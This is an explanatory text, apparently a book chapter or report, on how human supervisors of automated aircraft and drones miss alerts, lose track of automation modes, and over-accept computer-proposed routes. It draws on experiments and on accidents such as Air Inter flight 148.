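People missed more than 8% of the text alerts and responded to them about three seconds more slowly than to the other designs. Blinking text did no better than static text, although French controllers' screens had used blinking text since 1999 for the more urgent conflict warnings. Imbert and colleagues think the animated box worked better because it moved more jerkily and over a larger area, and because yellow is easier than red to see at the edge of vision. The halo and shadow mask attracted attention even faster, but people then made more errors in guiding their aircraft.

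The animated box was the best compromise in this experiment, and it is one of the few display changes with a measured effect on errors and not only on speed. But the miss rates probably understate the problem in real control rooms. Participants saw 40 alerts in about 20 minutes and had instructions to deal with them first, so they expected alerts. A controller who sees one conflict warning in a whole shift is more like the pilots who faced a true surprise.

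Operators can hear an alert wherever they are looking. Iani and Wickens (2007), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, had 40 pilots fly three simulated approaches to an airport. On the last one, a storm on the navigation map slowly changed direction shortly before the pilots had to choose between a short route and a detour. All the pilots could see the change on the map, and half also heard about it from air traffic control. Among pilots with a tunnel display, 40% of those who had only the map later recalled noticing the change, compared with 80% of those who also heard the call. Among pilots with conventional guidance, the figures were 0% and 40%.

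The call also affected which route pilots took. 75% of those who relied on the map stayed on the shorter route, compared with 45% of those who heard the call. The call did not measurably reduce their flying accuracy. However, when the storm was dangerous, the call told pilots to take the other route, so some of the benefit may have come from the instruction rather than the sound. Each comparison within a display type also had ten pilots per group.

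In this experiment, pilots who used the tunnel display were more likely to notice the storm, so the display did not narrow their attention. Perhaps it made the route easier to follow and left them more time to look around. They strayed an average of 15 metres from the planned path, compared with 203 metres for the other group. The storm also appeared on the same screen as the tunnel, whereas the surprising events that pilots missed in Wickens and colleagues' analysis were outside the window. A display that holds a supervisor's attention may therefore be a good place for an alert, even if it makes events elsewhere easier to miss.

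Touch cues do not depend on sight or hearing, and designers have also tried them for mode changes. The evidence for them in hazard monitoring is weaker, because the results for Wang and colleagues' vibrating vest come from self-ratings. Operators can learn where to look from a vibration on one side of the body, but they still need the screen to find out what is wrong.

### Keeping a list of changes

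An alert is of little use to a supervisor who was away from the screen when it appeared. Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John developed a tool called CHEX (Change History EXplicit) for this problem. It detects changes and lists each one in a table with the time, the aircraft's identity and a short description. Selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map, so the operator does not have to remember what the map looked like before.

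St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, tested CHEX with 35 people in a naval simulation. Participants watched about 50 aircraft and reported significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft suddenly losing height. About 36 such changes occurred in each 15-minute session. Five times per session, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

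One group had only the map and a panel of aircraft data. Each of the other groups also had one of four tools: CHEX, a high-speed replay of what they had missed, a replay with markers on changed aircraft, or markers that stayed on the map until the person reported the change. People with CHEX missed no changes and responded 57% faster than people with only the map and panel. The lasting markers also led to few misses, but they led to the most wrong reports because they showed which aircraft had changed but not how.

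The simple replay did not help people find changes, and in the comparison that separated easy from difficult changes, people who used it were slower than those with no aid. They still used it more than 30 times per session, and their use did not decline as the experiment went on. A supervisor's liking for a tool is therefore poor evidence that it reduces errors.

The CHEX result comes from very favorable conditions. The software never missed a significant change, and people only had to report what the table already showed. *Supporting dynamic change detection* describes a harder test, in which 51 students defended a ship in a radar simulation. They classified aircraft as hostile, uncertain or non-hostile from five pieces of data, judged how soon hostile ones would arrive and fired missiles at them. They also had to notice when an aircraft that had seemed harmless became hostile. About half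 of the students had CHEX.

The CHEX list did not help in this setting. Students with CHEX missed 14.9% of the critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Eye tracking showed that the CHEX group more often looked at a change and still failed to act on it. They also rated the task as more mentally demanding (7.2 versus 6.3 on a ten-point scale) and let hostile aircraft hit the ship significantly more often. They made little use of CHEX, which received only about 4% of their fixations.

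When the researchers removed the other tasks and gave the same list to a new group of students, it did improve detection. This suggests that CHEX helps only when users have attention to spare, which a supervisor may not have when changes are most frequent. The list's contents may also have mattered, because it included every change, about 33 in each four-minute scenario, and only eight of those were critical. St. John and colleagues' version listed only significant changes and made a popping sound with each new entry.

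It would make sense for a planning interface to limit such a list to changes that could alter the supervisor's next decision, and to show it when the supervisor returns to a vehicle after doing something else. Neither study tested this in a multitasking setting.

### Why most alerts can be false

Software that picks out important changes will sometimes be wrong, and even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare. Suppose a hazard occurs in one of every 1,000 one-minute intervals. The detector catches 95% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of the intervals without one. In 100,000 intervals there will be 100 hazards, of which it catches 95. The other 99,900 intervals will produce 999 false alarms. The probability that an alert is true is therefore

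95 / (95 + 999) = 0.087, or about 9%.

Catching every hazard would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 9.1%, because nearly all the alerts come from the much larger number of safe intervals. The designer can instead raise the threshold, so that the detector needs stronger evidence before it sounds. The sensitivity formula also applies to detectors, and gives this one a d′ of about 3.97. The table shows the effect of changing the threshold while sensitivity stays the same.

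| Threshold | Hazards detected | False-alarm rate | True alerts per 100,000 intervals | False alerts per 100,000 intervals | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| High | 81% | 0.1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Moving from the medium to the high threshold removes 90% of the false alarms but leaves 14 more hazards undetected. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed hazard does, whether the operator would have found it anyway, and how false alarms affect the operator's response to true alarms.

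### How people respond to unreliable alerts

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alert system. Compliance means acting as though there is a problem when the alert sounds, and reliance means acting as though all is well when it is silent. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested with 32 students whether false alarms reduce only compliance and missed hazards reduce only reliance.

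Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target on course while checking a hard-to-read gauge. If the gauge went outside its safe range, they had to press a key. After practice, they did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them. One group had no alerts, and another had a perfect system that announced each failure. A false-alarm-prone system announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. A miss-prone system gave no false alarms but announced only eight failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

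| Group | Sensitivity to failures (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect alerts | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| False-alarm-prone alerts | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Miss-prone alerts | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The students with false alarms were significantly worse at identifying failures than those with no alerts at all. They wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms, a form of misuse. They were also slower to respond to true alarms, taking 1.69 seconds compared with 0.37 seconds for students with the miss-prone system. When the miss-prone system gave no alert during a failure, students were misled only 5% of the time, because they kept checking the gauge.

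False alarms also reduced reliance. The false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. But even during silent periods they tracked the target less accurately than students with perfect alerts, which suggests they were checking the gauge anyway. Their average tracking error was 243 on the study's scale, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group, although this difference was not statistically significant. Dixon and colleagues report that an earlier eye-tracking study, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, also found that frequent false alarms made people look more at the raw data and less at their other work.

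The experiment is good evidence that false alarms cause errors as well as annoyance, but it does not prove that a false alarm is always worse than a miss. The false-alarm group heard 72 alerts and the miss-prone group heard eight, so the extra interruptions may explain part of the difference. The students could also find any failure the alarm missed by checking a gauge right in front of them. A drone operator may have no other sign that an engine is overheating, in which case a missed warning could be far more harmful.

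More than half of the alerts in the false-alarm-prone system were true, compared with 9% in the calculation above. People who work with rare hazards may therefore have even less reason to respond quickly. The experiment cannot show how much less, because a failure occurred in every second trial.

### Interruptions and alert floods

A true alert can also cause errors if it interrupts more important work. In Imbert and colleagues' study, the most intrusive alerts made people worse at guiding their aircraft, while the spoken call in Iani and Wickens's experiment did not measurably affect flying. This is probably because Imbert's shadow mask dimmed the picture people needed for their main task, whereas a pilot can listen while steering. If an alert leaves the current task visible, the supervisor has some choice about when to switch.

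People are also slower to report changes when they return from an interruption. In St. John and colleagues' study, people took 34% longer to report changes that occurred during an interruption than changes that occurred while they were watching, not counting the time the screen was blank. People with CHEX took about ten seconds to report each change from an interruption and one second for the others. The researchers think this was mostly because several changes were waiting at once, a delay that a better list could not remove.

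The number of alerts grows with the fleet. At the medium threshold, ten drones, each with ten separate detectors like the one in the example, would produce about 11 alerts every ten minutes, nearly all of them false. ANSI/ISA-18.2, a standard for alarm systems in process plants such as refineries, gives rough limits for a single operator: an average of one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, two is the most that is manageable, and more than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood. The drones' average rate would be above the flood limit.

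The high threshold would reduce alerts to about two every ten minutes, but the detectors would then miss roughly one hazard an hour instead of one every three hours. Designers can avoid this tradeoff only by improving the detectors' sensitivity, for example with better sensors or by combining several signs of the same fault.

The industrial limits are a useful starting point, but a refinery operator may need more or less time per alarm than someone rerouting a drone. A limit on the average rate is also little help when a squall hits five drones and the alarms for wind, speed, battery and route all sound within seconds. An interface could combine these alerts into one message about the squall that lists the five drones in order of urgency. This would reduce interruptions without discarding any warning, as long as the software does not include an unrelated engine fault in the same message.

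Ranking alerts by urgency also helps only if people can see the difference. Imbert and colleagues found that the blinking text for urgent conflicts was about as easy to miss as the static text for minor warnings. They suggest using both kinds of text only for minor matters, something like the animated box for serious alerts, and the halo and shadow mask only for extreme emergencies such as an imminent crash. If a planning interface dimmed the whole map for every low battery, the supervisor would repeatedly lose sight of the other drones.

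## Why do supervisors lose track of the automation's mode?

A supervisor can miss a mode change for the same reasons as any other change on a screen, but mode awareness requires more than noticing the change. It means knowing which mode is active, what the system will do in it and what would change it. When the label on a drone's status panel changes from SEARCH to HOLD, for example, the operator has to know what the drone will do while it holds and what would end the hold. An operator without that knowledge can easily make a mode error, which is an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the system is in another.

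Designers use modes because they save space and effort. A single knob can set a speed, an angle or an altitude, depending on the mode, so the supervisor has to remember or look up what it currently does. A modern autopilot typically has more than 20 modes.

### One input with two meanings

On 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320, flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg in cloud and darkness. Eighty-seven of the 96 people on board died. According to the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft began its descent at the right place but went down about four times too fast.

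A pilot could set the A320's autopilot to descend at a chosen slope in degrees (flight path angle mode) or at a chosen rate in feet per minute (vertical speed mode). The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111* describes how both modes used the same knob and the same small window. A slope of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33".

The crew had planned a descent of 3.3 degrees. The rate this produces depends on the aircraft's speed over the ground:

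rate of descent = ground speed × tan(angle).

At 145 knots an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet per minute, so a slope of 3.3 degrees gives a descent rate of 14,700 × 0.0577, or about 850 feet per minute. The table compares the two meanings of the same digits at that speed. The last column uses the 2,380 feet that flight 148 descended between levelling off at 5,000 feet and hitting the mountain at 2,620 feet.

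| Mode | Window shows | Rate of descent | Slope | Time to lose 2,380 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | -3.3 | 850 ft/min | 3.3° | 2 min 48 s |
| Vertical speed | -33 | 3,300 ft/min | 12.7° | 43 s |

The real aircraft hit the ground about 45 seconds after starting down.

The button for switching between these modes also changed how the autopilot steered. Vertical speed was paired with steering by heading, and flight path angle with steering by track over the ground. The air traffic controller had been giving the crew headings, so the captain was using heading mode. Unless he pressed the button before the descent, the knob would set a vertical speed.

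The Commission of Investigation could not establish why the aircraft descended so fast, but it called two explanations "quite probable". The captain may have believed the autopilot was in flight path angle mode, either because he forgot to change modes or because he pressed the wrong button. Or he may have known it was in vertical speed mode but dialled in the "33" he remembered from his briefing. The Commission considered a fault in the control unit possible but not very probable. The FAA account calls the pilots' error "highly probable", which is stronger than the Commission's wording.

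The inquiry used incident reports to help rank these explanations. Pilots in training often confused the two modes but usually corrected the error quickly. Cases that went unnoticed for some time seemed to occur about once in 100,000 flying hours. A320 operators had flown about 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, so that rate implies about 14 such cases. Over the same period, investigators knew of only one control unit that had corrupted pilots' entries. Both figures are rough, because reporting systems tend to undercount incidents.

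A more prominent mode label might have helped under only one of the two probable explanations. It could have corrected a captain who was wrong about the mode, but it would have given no new information to one who knew the mode and was thinking about something else. A window that showed "-3300" could have helped in both cases, because the number would have looked wrong. Later A320 displays add the two zeros, but the FAA account gives no error rates from before and after the change.

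Whatever caused the fast descent, the crew did not notice it. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) lists several signs available to them: the high vertical speed, the nose-down attitude and the increasing airspeed. But the pilots were late lining up with the approach and had to prepare the aircraft for landing at the same time, so they concentrated on their horizontal position. They spoke little and left out many of the required call-outs. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which could have given them a last chance to pull up.

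A ground station can create a similar ambiguity. On 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, injuring no one. FlightGlobal reported that its operators worked at two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew the drone from one while a colleague controlled the camera from the other. On the flying console, pushing a lever forward opened the engine's fuel valve, and moving it to the middle closed the valve. On the camera console, the matching lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle.

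During the flight the pilot's console locked up, so he transferred control to the camera console without first moving its lever forward. The lever's position had kept the camera's iris unchanged, but after the transfer the same position shut off the fuel, and the engine stopped.

In its summary *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007), the US National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to follow the checklist for switching consoles, together with the absence of a required flight instructor. It also named repeated, unresolved console lockups as a factor. Trouble connecting the drone to the same console had already delayed take-off that day, according to an extract in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. Following the checklist would have prevented the crash, but this relied on a pilot dealing with a frozen console at night to remember a hidden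 change in what the levers did. Software could instead block the transfer of control until the levers on both consoles match.

### Mode changes that nobody commanded

Automation can also change mode without a command. An autopilot does this when it reaches an assigned altitude, and a drone may do it when it loses its radio link. A supervisor who misses the change may later see the vehicle do something unexpected, which researchers call automation surprise.

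Randall Mumaw, a human-factors researcher at Boeing, pointed out in his talk *What's it doing now?* (2000) that the panel for selecting modes is separate from the display that shows which modes are active. He also thought that pilots tended to learn a limited set of procedures without a framework for reasoning about the system. Pilots who know only the procedures may not know what to expect when the automation departs from the usual sequence.

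In interviews reported by AeroSafety World (2010), pilots named mode transitions as a frequent source of errors, and one described treating the automation "like a bad copilot" and watching everything the aircraft did during a transition. Such close monitoring probably helps, but it uses some of the attention that the automation was supposed to free.

People can also activate a mode by accident. This happened in 2019 on Atlas Air flight 3591, a Boeing 767, with the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from an abandoned landing. *'Fundamental Weaknesses'* (Werfelman, 2020) reported that the first officer became disoriented and pushed the nose down into a steep descent. All three people on board died. The NTSB gave his response as the probable cause, and his concealment of earlier training problems also contributed, so the mode alone was not to blame.

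People and automation may also work toward different goals at the same time. In 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after the crew and the autopilot took conflicting actions. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) opens with this accident but finds the underlying problem across aircraft types, manufacturers, operators and regions.

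### Labels that do not show what will happen

A pilot who reads every mode label may still have trouble working out what the aircraft will do. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the simple question of what is controlling a Boeing 777's airspeed.

To find out whether the automation is controlling the speed, the pilot first reads the label for the autothrust, the system that adjusts engine power. If the label reads SPD, the autothrust is controlling the speed. If it reads HOLD or THR, the autothrust is engaged but is not controlling the speed. The pilot then has to read the pitch label, because the autopilot can also control speed by raising or lowering the nose. Only two pitch labels mean that the autopilot is controlling speed this way. Finally, the pilot has to check a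 third label to make sure the autopilot is on.

Losing track of the mode matters most when nothing is controlling the speed. In 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Li and colleagues cite the official finding that the crew's actions caused several autothrust and autopilot mode changes that the crew did not correctly perceive or interpret.

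The French inquiry had criticised such labels twenty years earlier, in the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993). It objected to showing modes as small pieces of text that pilots have to look at directly and then decode. It thought a crew could misread the situation at a glance and have little chance of being alerted to the mistake.

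### How to check a design for hidden modes

In 2002 Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a formal method for finding such problems before anyone uses the machine. The analyst lists the machine's states and the events that move it from one state to another, then builds a similar model of what a user would conclude from the manual and the display. The analyst also specifies which states the user must tell apart to do the task, then follows both models through every possible sequence of events and looks for points where they disagree.

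A hypothetical drone can be searching, holding with enough battery, holding with a low battery, or returning home. Its display has only three labels for these four states: SEARCH, HOLD and RETURN. According to the manual, pressing "resume" during a hold restarts the search. But the designers have added a safety rule that makes "resume" send the drone home if the battery falls to its reserve level during the hold.

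| Event | State of the drone | Label | What the operator should conclude from the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission starts | Searching | SEARCH | The drone is searching |
| Operator presses "pause" | Holding, enough battery | HOLD | "Resume" will restart the search |
| Battery reaches reserve level | Holding, low battery | HOLD | "Resume" will restart the search |
| Operator presses "resume" | Returning home | RETURN | The drone will search again |

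In the last row, the user's model is in one state and the machine is in another, which Degani and Heymann call an error state. The RETURN label reveals this mismatch only after the drone has turned for home. The cause is in the previous row, where two states share a label but respond differently to the same button.

The method also checks for two other kinds of disagreement. In a blocking state, the user can trigger a change that the manual and display do not mention, for example if pressing "pause" twice sent the drone home. In an augmenting state, the user has reason to expect a change that the machine will not make. This would happen if the designers disabled "resume" when the battery was low but left the manual unchanged.

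Designers could fix the drone's interface by giving the two kinds of hold different labels, such as "HOLD: resume to search" and "HOLD: resume to return", or by adding a separate button for returning home so that "resume" always means the same thing. The analyst can then run the check again, because a fix may create a new disagreement elsewhere.

With this method, software can search all the combinations, including rare ones that might never occur in a simulator test. Degani and Heymann also applied it to the autopilot of a commercial aircraft. But the method assumes that the user reads every label and remembers the manual. The A320 showed a different number format for each mode and named the active mode nearby, so the control could have passed a formal check, even though it probably misled the Air Inter captain. A good design must pass such a check, but passing does not show that people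 will use the design correctly.

### What pilots see and what they understand

To find out how much pilots monitor modes, Nadine Sarter, Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines. Each flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter in the other pilot's role. According to Mumaw, the researchers changed the runway before take-off, altered altitude restrictions and had air traffic control direct the aircraft off its programmed route, so the pilot had to restore the modes that followed that route. At three points they also changed a mode label artificially to see whether the pilot would notice. After the flight, the pilots took a test of how well they understood the automation.

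In the study, published in 2007, pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude much more than at the mode labels. They often failed to confirm that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic changes. Sometimes they looked at the label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. The study attributed these failures partly to displays that showed too little and partly to gaps in pilots' understanding of the more complex modes.

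Looking at the mode label therefore does not prove that a pilot knows what the automation is doing. A 777 pilot could read HOLD correctly and still not realise that the autothrust had stopped controlling the speed. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, add that people can also know something they have not looked at. A pilot who has just selected a mode, for example, may know that it is active without checking the label. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence, such as what pilots report and how they use the controls.

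The artificial label changes were a demanding test because they may have had no other sign, whereas a real mode change often shows in the aircraft's speed or height. Pilots who missed a changed label might still have caught a real problem by watching the instruments. In the Air Inter crash, though, the instruments showed the problem and the crew did not respond.

In 2006, Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker studied two-pilot crews, in which one pilot could notice what the other missed. Li and colleagues report that these crews did not visually check almost 40% of mode changes. Pilots may have expected some of those changes or inferred them from the aircraft's behaviour, so this figure is not an error rate. Still, it supports the earlier finding that pilots do not reliably check mode labels, and suggests that a second pilot does not solve the problem.

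One possible reason is that both pilots look at the same things. In an eye-tracking study of 17 Boeing 737 crews, the monitoring pilot's visual scan paralleled the flying pilot's instead of complementing it (Jarvis, 2017, *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*). Both pilots on flight 148 also concentrated on the aircraft's horizontal position. If two people supervise a fleet of drones, it may help to make one of them explicitly responsible for checking modes.

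All three eye-tracking studies tested airline pilots. Drone supervisors may depend on the display even more, because they can't feel the aircraft's nose drop or hear its engine change.

### Do touch cues help?

Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes a simulator study in which Aaron Sklar and Sarter tested vibrations as a signal of mode changes with 21 flight instructors. One group had only visual signals, another had only a vibrating wristband, and a third had both. A vibration on the inner wrist meant a change in the autothrottle, and one on the outer wrist meant a change in the mode that controls the aircraft's roll.

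Pilots who received only visual signals noticed 83% of the unexpected changes, while both groups that received vibrations noticed nearly all of them. In one case, pilots with the wristband responded in about two seconds instead of five, and for most other events they were about one second faster. The vibrations did not make pilots worse at the visual tasks they were doing at the same time.

These results show fewer missed changes and faster detection, but with only seven pilots per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The experiment also did not establish whether the pilots understood the new modes better or made fewer wrong inputs. The pilots sometimes missed a vibration when they were using that arm for something else, and Sarter warned that the aircraft's own vibrations could hide the signal.

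A more recent experiment did record wrong actions. In *Use of Tactile Alerts in Urban Air Mobility Vehicles* (Haneji, Leung and colleagues, 2023), ten people, most of them without aviation experience, supervised a simulated air taxi. Three times per flight, the autopilot veered off the route and then disengaged, and the person had to steer back. On some flights, the person felt a vibration on the arms or thighs when the autopilot disengaged.

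People first turned the wrong way on 4 of 30 occasions without vibrations and on 8 of 120 with them. Average response times were 2.4 seconds without vibrations and between 0.6 and 1.2 seconds with them, depending on the version. None of these differences was statistically significant, but people still gave the alerts an average trust rating of 5.9 out of 7. The vibration began three seconds after the vehicle left its route, and people had little else to do, so many had probably already seen the problem, and a busy supervisor might benefit more.

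Supervisors may also learn to ignore touch cues if the wristband vibrates for every mode change, since many changes are routine and they already know about them. Limiting vibrations to changes the supervisor did not command would make sense, although neither experiment compared this with signalling all changes.

### Do redesigned mode displays help?

Designers can instead put mode information where people already look. Li and colleagues added a green border to the airspeed, altitude or heading reading whenever the automation was controlling it. A pilot checking the speed could then see whether the automation was controlling it, without decoding three labels.

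Twenty people with between 40 and 11,000 hours of flying experience watched a recorded Boeing 777 approach with the ordinary display and with the green borders. They had to call out every mode change and every change of 10 knots in speed or 100 feet in altitude. With the borders, the average number of mode changes they called out rose from 3.5 to 4.8, and their mental demand ratings fell from 58 to 51 on a 100-point scale.

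The design therefore reduced omissions in this task, and the lower workload ratings suggest that it did so without making people work harder. But the instructions told participants to look for mode changes, so they expected them more than pilots do on an ordinary flight. Participants were asked to notice changes in the labels, not to explain what the new modes would do. Because they only watched a recording, the experiment could not show whether they would have chosen the right action.

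Green borders also probably would not have saved flight 148. They would have shown the crew that the autopilot was controlling the descent, which the crew already assumed, but not whether the autopilot's target was sensible.

A display of the predicted path deals with this problem more directly because it shows where the current mode and settings will take the vehicle. Flight 148 was descending at 3,300 feet per minute, so a side view of its predicted path would have shown a line running into the mountain less than a minute ahead. The tunnel displays that Iani and Wickens tested instead show the route the pilot should follow. A mode error would appear as a gap between the planned path and the predicted one.

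The Commission of Investigation recommended that designers study ways of showing the vertical profile, terrain and safe altitudes. It noted that the A320's navigation screen showed horizontal position in detail but had no vertical equivalent, and thought this might have encouraged the crew to concentrate on horizontal navigation. It also recommended showing the target vertical speed or angle on the main flight display, and making the units of the value in the window above the autopilot's knob unambiguous. These proposals are reasonable, but they are based on one accident, and the inquiry did not test how many errors they would prevent.

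A predicted path also has limits, because supervisors still have to look at it and it is only right if it includes later mode changes. In the formal example, a line showing the current hold would not reveal that pressing "resume" now sends the drone home, so the interface would also need to show what the button will do.

### Would fewer modes be safer?

Removing a mode removes the errors that depend on it. If the A320 had used one knob for vertical speed and another for angle, the captain could not have entered a rate of descent when he meant an angle by forgetting to press a button. He could still have reached for the wrong knob, but giving the knobs different shapes and positions could have made that mistake less likely. Similarly, the Nogales error could not have happened in that form if the fuel lever had never controlled a camera.

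The evidence for this remedy comes from accidents and the logic of the formal check. None of the experiments described above compared the same system with more and fewer modes, so they can't show how far errors would fall overall. Extra controls also take up space and give the supervisor more to find. Some modes, such as a drone's automatic return when it loses its radio link, are worth keeping because they protect the vehicle.

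Designers can still remove many double meanings without removing useful functions. They can give "resume" one effect, write out units in full and use the same control for the same job on every console. Where a mode has to change what a button does, they can label the button with the result, for example "Resume search" or "Return home". A supervisor who missed the mode change then sees what the button will do when they press it.

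## What happens to errors when the computer proposes the plan?

A computer can compare far more routes than a person can in the same time, so many planning interfaces give the supervisor a finished plan to approve or reject. The plans are usually good, but every planning program leaves out some factors, and sometimes those factors matter. Engineers call a program brittle if it works well in situations its designers foresaw and badly in others.

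The usual protection against brittleness is to let a person make the final decision. This may work less well when supervisors start from the computer's answer, because they may never come across the difficulties they would have found by working through the problem themselves. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared these ways of working in an experiment with 30 airline pilots.

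### Three ways to plan a detour

The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. In a three-hour session, about half of it training, each pilot used a planning program to decide how to handle storms on four simulated flights. One screen showed a map with the aircraft, its route, the current weather and the forecast for an hour ahead. A second screen showed the turbulence on each stretch of the route, and the fuel and arrival time for up to four alternative routes. The pilots thought aloud as they worked.

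The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the program:

- **Sketching:** The pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. The computer then worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- **Constraints:** The pilot could sketch, or could set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestion:** The pilot had both of these tools, but the computer also displayed a detour at the start of each case. It calculated this detour to avoid all turbulence and rain.

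A computer did the arithmetic even for the sketching pilots, so the experiment compared different amounts of help. All the pilots had access to the same weather data.

### When the computer's route was good

On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, a line of thunderstorms blocked the route, and pilots could pass it to the north or south. The southern storm looked smaller, but the southern detour had headwinds, used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer.

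Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, while all ten pilots with the automatic suggestion and nine of the ten with the constraints tool went north. The difference was statistically significant. Three of the sketching pilots had not opened the wind map, so they did not know about the headwinds. The computer always included the winds in its calculation.

The effect was subtler on an earlier flight, from Portland to the Chicago area. All 30 pilots went north of the storm, but some stayed farther from it than others. Nine of the ten pilots in each aided group took the computer's route, which passed close to the storm. Only two sketching pilots chose that route, while six stayed farther north. The pilots who stayed farther away said the storm might move or grow more than forecast.

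Layton and colleagues considered all the Portland routes reasonable, so none of these choices counts as an error. But the choices show that the computer's suggestion affected how much pilots thought about the forecast. Sketching also led two pilots on this flight to leave the original route later than was best for fuel.

### When the computer's route was poor

The researchers chose a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio because the computer would handle it badly. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area and changing unpredictably. The computer treated the forecast as certain, so it found a clear path to the east between two severe storms. But those storms might have grown together, and the route also passed very close to the predicted position of another intense storm. A western route was safer, but the computer offered it only if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain.

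The table shows how the three groups behaved on all four flights.

| Number of pilots out of ten | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland: took the computer's route close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland: did not take the faster northern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheyenne: took the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cheyenne: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
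| Albuquerque: took the computer's northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The result for the Cheyenne flight is the study's best-known finding. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The counts were four pilots and one. If the two designs were equally safe, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.30). An experiment would need more than 30 pilots per design to have a good chance of detecting a true rise in acceptance from 10% to 40%.

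The order of the flights may also have mattered. Every pilot did the Cheyenne flight third, after two flights on which the computer's routes had been good, so pilots in the aided groups had some reason to trust it. We cannot tell from this experiment whether they would have been more careful if the poor route had come first.

Sketching did not always lead to good routes either. One sketching pilot chose the eastern route without any suggestion from the computer, and another flew all the way around the eastern side of the storms, using 24% more fuel than the western route required.

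On the last flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, no route was clearly right. The computer's northern route saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was moving slowly towards it. A third of the pilots preferred the safer southern route. This was a reasonable choice between speed and safety, so it would be wrong to count every rejection of the computer's route as disuse.

### Why pilots accepted a route they did not prefer

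Automation bias seems an obvious explanation. It can lead to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation gave no warning, and errors of commission, such as accepting the eastern route, in which they follow its wrong advice.

But all ten pilots with the automatic suggestion looked at the radar picture for the Cheyenne flight, and nine worked out routes in more than one direction. So at least three of the four who chose the eastern route must have compared it with another route. Layton and colleagues concluded that labels such as "overreliance" are too shallow to help a designer, and looked for the steps that led to the decision.

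On the Portland flight, a pilot sketching a route had to choose each point in turn. At one point, the pilot had to either turn towards the destination or stay north for longer. To decide, the pilot zoomed in on the map and saw that the turn would pass close to the storm, which raised the question of what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Nearly all the pilots in the aided groups looked at the finished route on the national map, where it appeared to clear the storm, and did not look closely at that choice.

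The way pilots rejected alternatives also played a part on the Cheyenne flight. Several pilots in the automatic group worked out the western route but rejected it because moderate turbulence was forecast near the end. They saw no other plausible route, so they went back to the computer's suggestion. The psychologist Amos Tversky called this kind of strategy elimination by aspects, in which a person rejects an option because of one fault, without weighing all its advantages and disadvantages against those of the others.

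The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route made a similar mistake. He picked each point by asking which way led farthest from the nearest storm, and these local choices took him east before he had considered the whole route. After the flight, both he and one of the pilots who had accepted the computer's suggestion told the researchers that they would have preferred the western route. They could apparently recognise the better plan but had not compared the two properly when choosing.

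This explanation is based on what pilots said and did, and the experiment did not test it separately. It does suggest a remedy that keeps the computer's help. An interface could zoom in on the riskiest part of a suggested route and show what would happen if the storm moved. The coastguard operator, for instance, could see the narrowest gap between the drone's route and the fog, and how far the fog could drift before closing it.

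### Does the result hold for other planners?

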